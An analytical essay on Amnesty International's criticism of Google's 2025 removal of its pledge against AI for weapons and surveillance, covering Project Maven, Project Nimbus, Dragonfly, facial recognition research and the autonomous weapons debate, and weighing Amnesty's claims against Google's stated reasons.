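# Amnesty International's response to Google dropping its pledge on AI weapons and surveillance

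## What Google promised in 2018 and what it removed in 2025

Google's AI Principles, the rules it publishes for its own AI work, used to include a promise not to pursue AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Google removed that promise on 4 February 2025. Two days later, Amnesty International called the decision shameful in *Global* (2025), a press release based on a comment by its researcher Matt Mahmoudi. Amnesty asked Google to reverse the change and asked states to adopt binding rules for these technologies.

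The promise, often called the 2018 pledge, was a section of the AI Principles that listed four kinds of AI application Google would not pursue. Much of the argument about it concerns how directly software contributes to killing. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Target-generation software analyses data and proposes people or places to attack, but leaves the formal decision to a human. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the use of either in war and requires the warring parties to spare civilians and take precautions when they attack.

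### Project Maven

The pledge grew out of a contract to analyse drone video. In April 2017 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. In a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he gave the team the first task of fielding software to take over part of the work of watching drone footage in the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would detect and classify objects in the video and alert analysts. The department said that the project would start with 38 classes of objects and that its analysts had millions of hours of video to get through.

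Work presented Maven as an intelligence tool. But analysts pass what they find to people who decide on strikes, and Castelino's article for the Arms Control Association, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), described Maven as a programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes and help prepare the way for fully autonomous strikes. Because both descriptions fit the same software, it is hard to write a rule that covers it.

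Google signed an 18-month Maven contract in September 2017, and the news site Gizmodo made it public the following March. Employees then petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that they also asked him to draft, publish and enforce a clear policy on such work. About 4,000 people signed the petition, which said that "Google should not be in the business of war". At least a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

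On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the Pentagon drone contract lapse in March 2019. But Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) noted that her division was still pushing for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to forgoing other military contracts involving AI. Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June.

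### The four exclusions

Pichai's post on the Google blog set out seven objectives for AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed the applications the company would not "design or deploy".

The first exclusion covered technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The word "overall" meant that Google itself would weigh harms against benefits. Where it saw a material risk of harm, it would still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would add safety constraints.

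Google ruled out weapons without weighing their benefits against their harms, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. "Principal purpose" refers to what a product is mainly for, so the rule excluded a missile's guidance system but not a database, even if an army kept its target lists there. "Implementation" refers to what someone has actually built, so a general image-recognition model could be excluded once an engineer fitted it into a weapon. "Directly" narrows the rule further, because most military software contributes to injury only through a chain of other people's decisions.

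This wording clearly rules out autonomous weapon systems. It probably also rules out target-generation software, whose main purpose is choosing whom to attack, though a defender could argue that the link to the attack is indirect because an officer approves each strike. Maven is harder to classify because labels on drone video serve many purposes, some of them lethal. Pichai's post did not mention the project or say whether the new rule would have stopped it.

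The third exclusion covered technologies that gather or use information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", which left Google free to work on other surveillance. Pichai named no treaty, court or UN body as the source of those norms. States disagree widely about what surveillance is acceptable, so the strength of the promise depended almost entirely on whose standard Google chose.

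The last category Google ruled out was technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Those principles include international humanitarian law. Read literally, the word "purpose" limits the clause to tools designed for unlawful ends, so it does not cover a tool with a lawful purpose that a customer uses unlawfully.

Google listed factors it would consider for technologies with several uses, including the technology's primary purpose, how unique it was, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. It did not say how much each factor would count. A company that sells the same cloud service to banks, hospitals and armies could expect these factors to favour the sale.

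Pichai wrote that while Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons", it would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Google's *AI Principles*, a PDF edition, ends the list of four exclusions with a sentence that is not in Pichai's post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

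Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in his headline on the day of the announcement, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, still welcomed the pledge. Castelino thought it was unclear whether the principles could hold Google accountable or keep it out of another project like Maven.

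### Project Nimbus

The best-documented test of the pledge is Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Israel announced the signing in May 2021, and Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) reported that the project would serve the military as well as the civilian public sector. According to Communications Today's *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*, Finance Ministry officials said the contracts would keep the service running even if the companies were pressured to boycott Israel. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, puts the value at $1.2 billion and reports that the terms bar both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies.

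Google has said for years, in much the same words, that Israeli ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud under the contract and agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It says the contract is not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to ...". Google's standard cloud terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm. If those terms apply, Israel has contractually agreed to something close to the weapons exclusion.

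Whether Google's standard terms apply to Project Nimbus is in dispute. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) drew on a 63-page overview from the Israeli government's procurement site. According to the overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" govern the cloud services, and the government may use anything in the supplier's catalogue in any way. Israel's Finance Ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they differ from the standard ones. A Google spokesperson repeated the company's usual statement and declined to discuss the adjusted terms.

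The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal documents from before the deal, in which Google staff expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. They also noted that Google could not restrict what the Defense Ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, moved to the cloud. The same documents support Google on one point, which is that Nimbus covers unclassified work and a separate contract handles classified work. But unclassified work can still be military. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* reports that Google expected $525 million from the Defense Ministry between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government.

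The New York Times also reported that Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to assess the deal, advised the company to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military and to write the AI Principles into the contract. Including the principles would have barred Israel from using Nimbus for weapons or surveillance, but Israel did not add them. Google did obtain the right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. That right seems to conflict with what a Finance Ministry lawyer told reporters soon after the award, that the tender requirements did not let Google terminate service. Perhaps Google can suspend a single user but cannot leave the contract, though outsiders cannot check this without the adjusted terms.

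In October 2024 an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company made sure its Nimbus work was consistent with the AI Principles. Walker answered that the acceptable use policy and terms of service covered everything on the public cloud. Those rules were separate from the 2018 pledge, which governed what Google itself would design or deploy and which customers had never signed.

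None of this proves that Google broke the pledge. The company says it reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI Principles. Breese, citing earlier reporting, writes that Israel's Defense Ministry has used Google's tools to identify and surveil Palestinians. The digital rights group EFF, which wants Google to suspend services where it sees a credible risk of serious harm, conceded in 2026 that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for every company involved. The tools Google supplied include software that detects objects in images and video, which is roughly what it had built for Maven. Injury is not the principal purpose of such software when it is sold from a catalogue to a whole government. The weapons exclusion could cover it only through the word "implementation", and Google had agreed to a contract under which its own staff expected it to see very little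 of the implementation.

### The text before and after

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that an Internet Archive copy of the page from 30 January 2025 still listed all four exclusions. On 4 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post that also presented the company's annual report on AI risk. They cited the spread of AI and the global competition for leadership in it, but did not mention that Google had removed the list.

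The replacement, Google's *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table pairs each exclusion with the nearest wording in the new text.

| What Google excluded in 2018 | Nearest wording in 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Deploying AI where "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Google kept the test and dropped the heading "will not pursue" |
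| Weapons, and technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly facilitate injury | None | Removed |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None specific; a general line on "promoting privacy and security" | Removed |
| Technologies with a purpose contrary to international law and human rights | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles | A prohibition became an aim |

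The words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in the new principles. Google had ruled out three of the four applications regardless of the benefits, but it now weighs every project case by case. The principles still refer to international law and human rights, but the same sentence also lists "user goals" among the things Google should align with. When the user is a defence ministry, those goals may conflict with human rights, and the principles do not specify which takes priority.

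Google also dropped some smaller promises. In 2018 it had said it would give people an opportunity for notice and consent in its use of data, and opportunities for explanation and appeal. The new text refers to human "oversight" instead of human "direction and control". Hassabis and Manyika said Google will still take into account whether a technology is bespoke or general-purpose, and that its terms of use still prohibit illegal use of its services.

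Outsiders could have judged a Google product against the old weapons clause. For example, anyone who learned that Google had built a missile targeting system could have called it a breach. Oversight and due diligence, however, are internal processes, so outsiders have to rely largely on what Google chooses to disclose to know whether it has carried them out. When Tiku and De Vynck asked Google specific questions about its weapons and surveillance policies, a spokesperson declined to answer.

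## What Amnesty had argued about Google, surveillance and autonomous weapons before 2025

In June 2018, a week after Google published its AI Principles, an Amnesty researcher publicly questioned whether they would restrain the company. Amnesty later campaigned against a Google search engine for China and against Google's advertising business. It also investigated facial recognition and pressed for a ban on autonomous weapon systems.

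### The UN Guiding Principles

Google wrote the 2018 pledge itself and could drop it without anyone's consent. Amnesty measures companies against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which Google does not control. Under these principles, every company should respect human rights throughout its operations. Amnesty explained in *Surveillance Giants* (2019), a report on Google and Facebook, that this responsibility applies even where a government fails to protect people's rights, and that obeying national law is not enough to meet it. The responsibility also applies whatever a company has pledged.

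A company's obligations depend on how it is involved in a harm. If a cloud company unlawfully tracks its own users, it causes the harm and must stop and provide a remedy. If it instead builds a tool that helps a police force track peaceful protesters, it contributes to a harm that the police commit. It must then end its contribution, use its influence over the police to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy.

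The company might also sell ordinary storage to a police force that, without the company's encouragement, keeps unlawful files there. Under the Guiding Principles, the company is then directly linked to the harm. It has to use its influence to stop the abuse and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it does not itself owe the victims a remedy.

The boundaries between these cases are blurred, and a company has an interest in describing itself as merely linked to an abuse. A supplier that learns of an abuse and carries on unchanged can end up contributing to it. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should therefore also carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harms their business might do, acting on what they find and being open about both.

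The standard's main weakness is that no court enforces it directly. But Google says it upholds the Guiding Principles, so its dispute with Amnesty is about what the principles require.

### Project Dragonfly

Two months after Google published the AI Principles, The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Project Dragonfly. The design blacklisted phrases such as "human rights" and "student protest". It also linked searches to users' phone numbers and shared their search histories with a Chinese partner company, so the Chinese authorities could have found out who was searching for what.

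Later that month Amnesty and 13 other human rights groups wrote to Google that it risked "directly contributing to, or [becoming] complicit in, human rights violations". These terms come from the Guiding Principles and here meant that Google would be helping the Chinese state commit abuses. In November Amnesty launched a petition and called demonstrations outside Google offices in the United States, Europe, Australia and Hong Kong. It also released a mock recruitment video for engineers with "absolutely no morals". Joe Westby, Amnesty's researcher on technology and human rights, argued that if the largest search engine gave in to China, other companies would follow and other repressive governments would ask for the same.

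Pichai called Dragonfly an experiment and defended the idea behind it, saying that Google's mission was to provide information to everyone and that China had 20 per cent of the world's people. His argument has some merit, since a censored search engine might still tell people things they could not otherwise find out, but it does not justify linking searches to phone numbers. Google had closed an earlier censored search engine in China in 2010, citing censorship and the targeting of activists, and its executives had not explained why those concerns no longer applied.

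In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a US Senate hearing that the company had terminated Project Dragonfly. Harding (2019), in *Google Has 'Terminated' Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, gave Google's employees much of the credit. Hundreds of them signed an open letter opposing Dragonfly and supporting Amnesty's campaign. The letter first appeared the day after Amnesty launched its petition. Mike Pence, then US vice-president, had also demanded that Google drop the project, so it is hard to tell how much Amnesty's pressure mattered.

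Amnesty welcomed the news, but Westby pointed out in *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* that Google had still not ruled out similar projects. He asked Pichai to state that the company would not take part in any project in China that undermined human rights.

### The case against Google's advertising business

*Surveillance Giants* dealt with Google's own business rather than work it might do for governments, arguing that advertising, which brought in 84 per cent of Google's revenue, was itself causing harm. The report makes a legal argument drawing on UN documents, court rulings, journalism and academic studies. Amnesty gave Google and Facebook a chance to respond before publishing it.

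Amnesty's argument starts from how Google makes money. Google offers useful services for free and collects data on what people search for, where they go and which websites they visit. Its software uses the data to build profiles and predict people's interests and behaviour. Advertisers pay to reach the groups they choose, though Google does not sell them the data. Better predictions bring in more money and require more data, so Google has a constant incentive to collect more, including from people who never signed up for its services. Amnesty cited a study in which an idle Android phone sent Google 900 data points in 24 hours.

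International law permits interference with privacy only if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. UN human rights bodies have told states that indiscriminate mass surveillance fails this test, even when the aim is national security, because nobody assesses whether watching each person is necessary. Amnesty International applied the same reasoning to companies. Google tracks billions of people without any such assessment, and does so to sell advertising. Amnesty concluded that tracking on this scale can never be a permissible interference with privacy.

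Amnesty argued that users' consent to Google's surveillance counts only if they can refuse. The right to privacy includes control over one's own information, so people can choose to share it. But Google handled more than 90 per cent of internet searches, and its Android system ran most of the world's smartphones, so anyone who rejected Google's terms would lose services that are hard to live without.

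Amnesty also drew on a less familiar part of the right to privacy, the freedom to decide how to present oneself to others. People show different sides of themselves to their family, friends and employer. Profiling takes away some of that freedom, because a company's guesses about someone can affect which housing adverts they see or whether they get a loan.

If this is right, better privacy settings cannot solve the problem, because the harm comes from the business model. Google's advertising would also have been hard to reconcile with the surveillance exclusion in the 2018 pledge, though Google evidently did not think its advertising violated the norms the pledge referred to.

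Facebook objected to the comparison with governments, saying that nobody has to sign up for its services. Amnesty replied that the UN Human Rights Committee requires protection of privacy against companies as well as states. This shows that companies can violate privacy, but it doesn't show that collecting data with a user's agreement is a violation. The argument therefore depends on the claim that people have no real choice, which is more convincing for trackers hidden on other companies' websites than for a service that people can easily avoid.

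Amnesty argued that profiling can also endanger freedom of thought and opinion, because a company that knows a great deal about people can influence them without their noticing. Google had used targeted search adverts to try to dissuade potential supporters of Islamist terrorism, and Amnesty warned that others could use the same method for worse purposes. It also argued that YouTube's recommendations promote false and inflammatory videos because these keep people watching. YouTube's chief executive denied that profit made the company slow to act on harmful videos.

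Profiling can also lead to discrimination, because advertisers can use it to exclude groups of people. Most of Amnesty's evidence for this was about Facebook, which for years let advertisers exclude people by ethnicity from adverts for housing and jobs, and its evidence against Google was more limited.

The report's discussion of government access to data is the part closest to the later dispute about AI. Amnesty called the companies' stores of data a "honeypot" for state agencies. Documents Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 showed that Google had faced secret legal orders to hand over customers' data and that the US National Security Agency had also bypassed security at Google's data centres. Amnesty credited technology companies with expanding encryption and challenging government demands in court, but argued that the risk would remain as long as they had a financial reason to collect so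 much data.

Senior Google staff talked to Amnesty before publication and said that the company carries out human rights due diligence across its business. Associated Press' *Google and Facebook's business models are a threat to human rights* (2019) reports that Google disputed the findings but offered no response on the record. However, Decision Marketing's *Digital ad duopoly threat to human rights, says Amnesty* quotes a short statement in which Google said it had "built tools to give people more control over their information". Amnesty had discussed one of these tools in the report, which let users have their location data deleted automatically, but only after Google had kept it for at least three months. Google's statement did not address Amnesty's main claim that the scale of the tracking could never be proportionate.

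Amnesty asked governments to make human rights due diligence a legal duty and to stop companies from requiring people to consent to data collection for advertising in order to use a service. It also asked Google and Facebook to find another business model. By 2019 it was writing that self-regulation in the technology industry was ending.

### Facial recognition in New York, Hebron and East Jerusalem

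Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. Mahmoudi, the researcher behind the February 2025 statement, led Amnesty's research on how police and soldiers use the software, first in New York and later in the occupied Palestinian territories.

According to Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, New York police used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, half of them in 2019. The department refused a freedom of information request from Amnesty and others, so Amnesty had to work from the cameras, which outsiders could see. For its Ban the Scan campaign, it gave volunteers Google Street View images of the city's intersections and asked them to tag the cameras. Three volunteers checked each intersection. Biometric Update's *New York Surveillance City* reports that more than 5,500 volunteers found 15,280 cameras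 in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. The final count for the whole city was more than 25,500.

In 2022 Amnesty and several data scientists compared the map with demographic data and with police statistics on stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Amnesty found that areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with a higher proportion of non-white residents had a higher concentration of cameras, and that the surveillance particularly affected people the police already targeted for stop-and-frisk.

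These figures show where the police could use facial recognition, not where they did. The count includes private cameras, and the police may never have asked for footage from many of them. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, gave a different reason for the department's work in these areas. He told ABC News that the victims of violent crime in the city were "overwhelmingly" people of colour and wanted the police to arrest those responsible, Good Morning America reported. This might explain why some areas have more cameras, but not why the department would not disclose how it used the software.

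*Automated Apartheid*, which Amnesty published in May 2023, relies more on testimony. Researchers interviewed Palestinian families, activists and students in Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022. They combined the interviews with their own observations, open-source material and earlier reporting.

The report's main discovery was Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at Israeli military checkpoints in Hebron. Amnesty International (2023) found that it scans Palestinians' faces and adds them to large databases without their consent. Eyad, a resident, told the researchers that soldiers can stop a man from reaching his own house by telling him his name is not in the database. In East Jerusalem, Amnesty found that use of facial recognition had grown, especially after protests and near Israeli settlements. It concluded that the technology helps Israel maintain a system of apartheid, a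 legal judgement that Israel rejects.

The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the military responded that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". Amnesty had found that Red Wolf relied on databases that contained only Palestinians, and objected to this specifically. The military's answer gives a reason to run checkpoints but does not explain why security required such databases. Amnesty's evidence is also limited, because residents can describe what happens to them at a checkpoint but cannot know how the software works or who else uses the data.

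Amnesty linked Chinese and Dutch companies to the surveillance in Hebron and East Jerusalem, so the report is not evidence that Google supplied it. It is relevant to Google because it describes the kind of harm that a supplier of surveillance technology could contribute to or be directly linked to.

### Autonomous weapons

Amnesty first raised concerns about weapons with Google over Project Maven. In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google’s new principles*, Abdul Rahim (2018) argued that if Maven broke the new principles, Google had no excuse for letting the contract run out instead of cancelling it at once, and that if Maven did not break them, the principles must have fundamental loopholes. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that is contributing to a harm should stop, even if it has already signed a contract to do the work.

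She also asked who would decide which principles of international law were "widely accepted", the phrase Google had used in the pledge. She called for a total ban on fully autonomous weapon systems, a demand Amnesty shared with its partners in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and suggested that Google could win back trust by publicly supporting the ban.

Much of the case for a ban rests on the right to life. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Abdul Rahim argued that this takes human judgement, including the ability to understand what people intend, and that machines cannot reproduce it. For example, a soldier may recognise that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender when a machine detects only the rifle. Amnesty has also opposed using such weapons in policing, where the law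 is stricter and allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

Campaigners also argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. This objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, because nobody would have considered whether the particular person should die. They warn of discrimination too, since software that recognises some groups less accurately would make more mistakes about them. Abdul Rahim raised a related concern about American courts that used algorithms to help determine sentences. In May 2018 Amnesty and Access Now, a digital rights group, had launched the Toronto Declaration, a set of principles for avoiding discrimination in machine learning.

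The accountability gap is the problem of who answers for an unlawful killing when a machine selected the target. The commander may not have known that the machine would attack that person. The programmers may have finished their work years earlier without knowing where an army would use the machine. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict none of them. Punishing the machine would be pointless, so the victim's family might have no one to hold responsible.

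The United States made the strongest case against a ban in a 2018 paper to UN talks on conventional weapons. It argued that autonomous functions could save civilian lives, for instance by identifying military targets more accurately or by making a munition disable itself when it misses. A ban would give up those benefits. The United States also holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that the people who use them remain responsible for the results.

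This is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot comply with the law, since that claim becomes weaker as machines improve. It is less convincing on accountability, because even if a state declares a commander responsible, prosecutors still have to prove what the commander knew. Greater accuracy also does not address the argument from dignity.

The campaign later proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that operate without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control means that a person has to understand, judge and answer for each use of force. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, with Russia and India among those against. States had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2024.

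A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped Maven, because people still decided on the strikes. Abdul Rahim objected to Maven on other grounds, citing credible allegations that American drones had killed people unlawfully. She argued that Google could be implicated in such strikes by helping the drone programme in any capacity, but acknowledged that secrecy made Google's exact role unclear. Under the Guiding Principles, that role would affect whether Google was contributing to any unlawful strikes or was only directly linked to them.

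## Amnesty's statement of February 2025 and how its claims hold up

Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) consists of four paragraphs from Mahmoudi and some background notes. Mahmoudi's argument is about what Google now allows itself to do. The statement contains no new research and does not accuse Google of building any particular weapon.

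### What Amnesty claimed

Mahmoudi said Google had set a "dangerous precedent" after years of recognising that its AI should not contribute to human rights violations. He warned that AI could "fuel surveillance and lethal killing systems at a vast scale". He said Google's products could now power mass surveillance, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", and target-generation software "designed to speed up the decision to kill".

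A signature strike is an attack on people chosen for their pattern of behaviour rather than their known identity. For example, an analyst might pick out a group of men because they drive in convoy to a compound that fighters use, although wedding guests can also drive in convoy. In a semi-automated version, software would look for such patterns in video or phone data, and a person would approve the attack.

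None of the three products requires a machine to make the final decision to kill. Surveillance may not lead to an attack, and in the other two cases a human still formally decides. Amnesty's concern therefore extended beyond autonomous weapon systems to the early stages of the kill chain, the military sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Like Maven, all three products would fall outside a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

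Human approval may be a weak safeguard if software proposes targets faster than people can check them. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a reason to doubt that people can keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. The same bias could affect an officer who has a minute to review each name on a list.

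The warning about scale is plausible. The number of analysts used to limit how many people an army or police force could watch, and software removes much of that limit. The Pentagon started Maven for roughly this reason. BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* quotes the annual Doomsday Clock assessment of global dangers, according to which militaries had already used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East. But greater scale does not make an activity unlawful, and an army could use similar software to check for civilians before it attacks. Amnesty allowed for this by saying that AI "could" have these effects. The warning also applies to AI from any supplier, so it counts against Google only if Google's decision made a difference.

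Amnesty also made Google's old policy sound stricter than it was. It referred to a prohibition on AI for "weapons and surveillance tools", but Google had ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) made a similar mistake, saying that Google had promised not to develop AI whose primary purpose was surveillance.

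### Google's reasons and its supporters

Hassabis and Manyika gave Google's reasons in the post that announced the new principles. They wrote that since 2018 AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology becoming as pervasive as mobile phones, with countless organisations building on it. They added that Google had learned more about the risks, and that the G7 group of large economies, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks for using AI safely. They seem to imply that a company needs its own list less once common standards exist.

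The rest of their case was political. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They said companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They presumably thought that authoritarian states will build military AI whatever Google does, so if engineers in democracies refuse to help, the armies that answer to voters and courts could end up with worse tools.

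Hassabis and Manyika also said that Google's work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that Google would assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Amnesty's statement reported the national security argument but left out these commitments, so readers would not have learned from it that Google had kept any limits.

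Some outsiders agreed with Google. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that AI was increasingly important to the US military. He said it made sense for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality", and that the government had worked with technology companies on how to use AI responsibly.

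DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, supported the change in an unsigned editorial, *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*. It argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that their citizens have a duty to support the people who protect them. It also pointed out that other contractors, including Palantir and Anduril, had stepped in while Google stayed out of military AI, so on this view a refusal by Google does not remove the risks.

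This last argument is serious, because Google's refusal may save nobody if another company will supply equivalent software. But it does not settle what Google should do, because under the UN Guiding Principles a company is responsible for its own part in an abuse even if a competitor would have taken its place. Google might reply that it would be a more careful supplier than its competitors. Its ability to be careful would depend on how much it could see of its customers' work, and its own staff had expected to see very little under Project Nimbus.

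Google's published reasons also do not explain why it had to drop the weapons exclusion. They support working with democratic governments on national security, but the 2018 pledge already allowed that in many areas, and the post never mentions weapons. Nor do the new principles restrict Google to democratic customers, since the remarks about democracies appear only in the post. The appeal to common standards is weakest on the use of AI in combat, where even DeepLearning.AI's editorial conceded that no widely accepted global framework exists.

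Lilly Irani, a former Google employee and a professor at the University of California at San Diego, doubted that the reference to international law meant much. She told Tiku and De Vynck that the 2018 principles had also contained one, and that "we've seen those limits routinely broken by the U.S. state". Hassabis had described a much stricter rule in a 2015 interview, saying that the terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind barred anyone from ever using its technology for military or surveillance purposes. He did not explain in the post why he had changed his mind.

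The post did not discuss money either, although DeepLearning.AI's editorial called military AI a massive business opportunity. The BBC reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced at about the same time that it would spend $75 billion on AI projects in 2025. That spending gave Google another reason to want military customers, though it doesn't show that the company's stated reasons were insincere.

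### Whether Google set a precedent

Google was one of the last large AI companies to loosen its rules on military work, so "precedent" is an odd word for its decision. Three months earlier, Meta had opened Llama, its family of freely available language models, to US defence agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) listed Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir among Meta's partners. Some of the work was routine, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents, but another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

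Meta also departed from its own published rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) contrasted the decision with the company's acceptable use policy, which prohibited some kinds of project. OpenAI and Anthropic also relaxed their policies in 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was working with Anduril on technology for the Pentagon, and Anthropic had joined Palantir in offering its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. Microsoft and Amazon had worked with the Pentagon for much longer. Tiku and De Vynck wrote that Google's restrictions had made it an outlier.

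Amnesty's argument about precedent is stronger if it refers specifically to weapons. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still claimed not to allow their AI to harm people. Google dropped its weapons exclusion and put no specific limit in its place.

The change could also have set a precedent for how companies treat their promises. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that Google evidently felt able to make the change without a significant backlash. Google's pledge was well known and had followed a revolt by its own staff. If Google could drop it without much backlash, other companies had less reason to fear one for dropping theirs. Human Rights Watch likewise predicted a "race to the bottom". These predictions are reasonable, but Amnesty offered no evidence that any company was about to follow Google, and several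 had already moved before Google did.

### What the change allows Google to sell

Amnesty said the decision "enables" Google to sell products that power mass surveillance and killing. Google had removed only its own rule, so the claim's accuracy depends on whether that rule had been preventing such sales.

The pledge had prevented less than Amnesty implied. When Google published the AI Principles in 2018, it said in a separate post about its cloud business that it would not support the use of AI for "weaponized systems" and would turn down certain government contracts. But it promised to keep doing other cloud work for governments, including the military. It also warned customers that it could not control every use they made of its technology.

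The change probably matters most for target-generation software. The weapons exclusion would probably have stopped Google from building it for an army, and Google can now consider such work. But if the army's own engineers built the system with general-purpose tools rented from Google, Google could argue, as it could have under the old rule, that it had supplied only ordinary computing. Much the same applies to drone software, depending on whether Google makes it to order or sells a general image-recognition tool.

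Amnesty's claim is weakest on mass surveillance. In 2019 Amnesty argued that Google's advertising business was a form of mass surveillance that could never be compatible with the right to privacy. Google ran that business the whole time the pledge was in force. It also sold AI to a military in that period. Tiku and De Vynck, citing earlier reporting by the Washington Post, wrote that Google gave Israel's Defense Ministry and armed forces greater access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, more than a year before it changed the principles. If Google was already doing these things under the pledge, dropping it did not make them possible.

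So Amnesty was right that Google had opened the way to custom work on weapons, but the change made much less difference to sales of general-purpose tools. Amnesty was careful to say what Google could do without predicting what it would do. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, went further, saying that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

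### Asking for a pledge while calling self-regulation a facade

Mahmoudi wanted Google to restore its limits, yet in the same statement he called self-regulation by technology companies a "facade" and said that states must adopt binding rules. If companies' promises about their own conduct are a facade, there seems to be little point in asking Google to make one again.

The demands are compatible if Amnesty's complaint is that companies offer promises in place of law. A promise too weak to replace a law can still be useful while there is no law, because it gives employees, investors and critics a public standard to hold the company to. Human Rights Watch, which also wanted binding law, said it was unclear how far Google had followed its old principles, but that workers had at least been able to cite them. In September 2022, for instance, Google employees and Palestinian activists used the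 principles to argue that Google should leave Project Nimbus.

Some of Alphabet's investors valued the pledge for a similar reason. In ImpactAlpha, they complained that Google had replaced a "red line" with a framework that left everything to its discretion. They said they no longer had an objective way to judge when the company would refuse a risky contract. Without a public limit, outsiders need to see the contracts. In a July 2026 letter, US senator Elizabeth Warren told Google and other companies that nobody could assess the safeguards in their new Pentagon agreements without the full text, which neither the companies nor the Pentagon had released (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

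The wait for binding law could also be long. Computer Weekly reported that most countries favour international controls on AI weapons, but that speakers at a 2024 conference in Vienna blamed a few powerful states, including the United States, Britain and Israel, for holding them back. Google has supplied the governments of two of those states with cloud services or AI.

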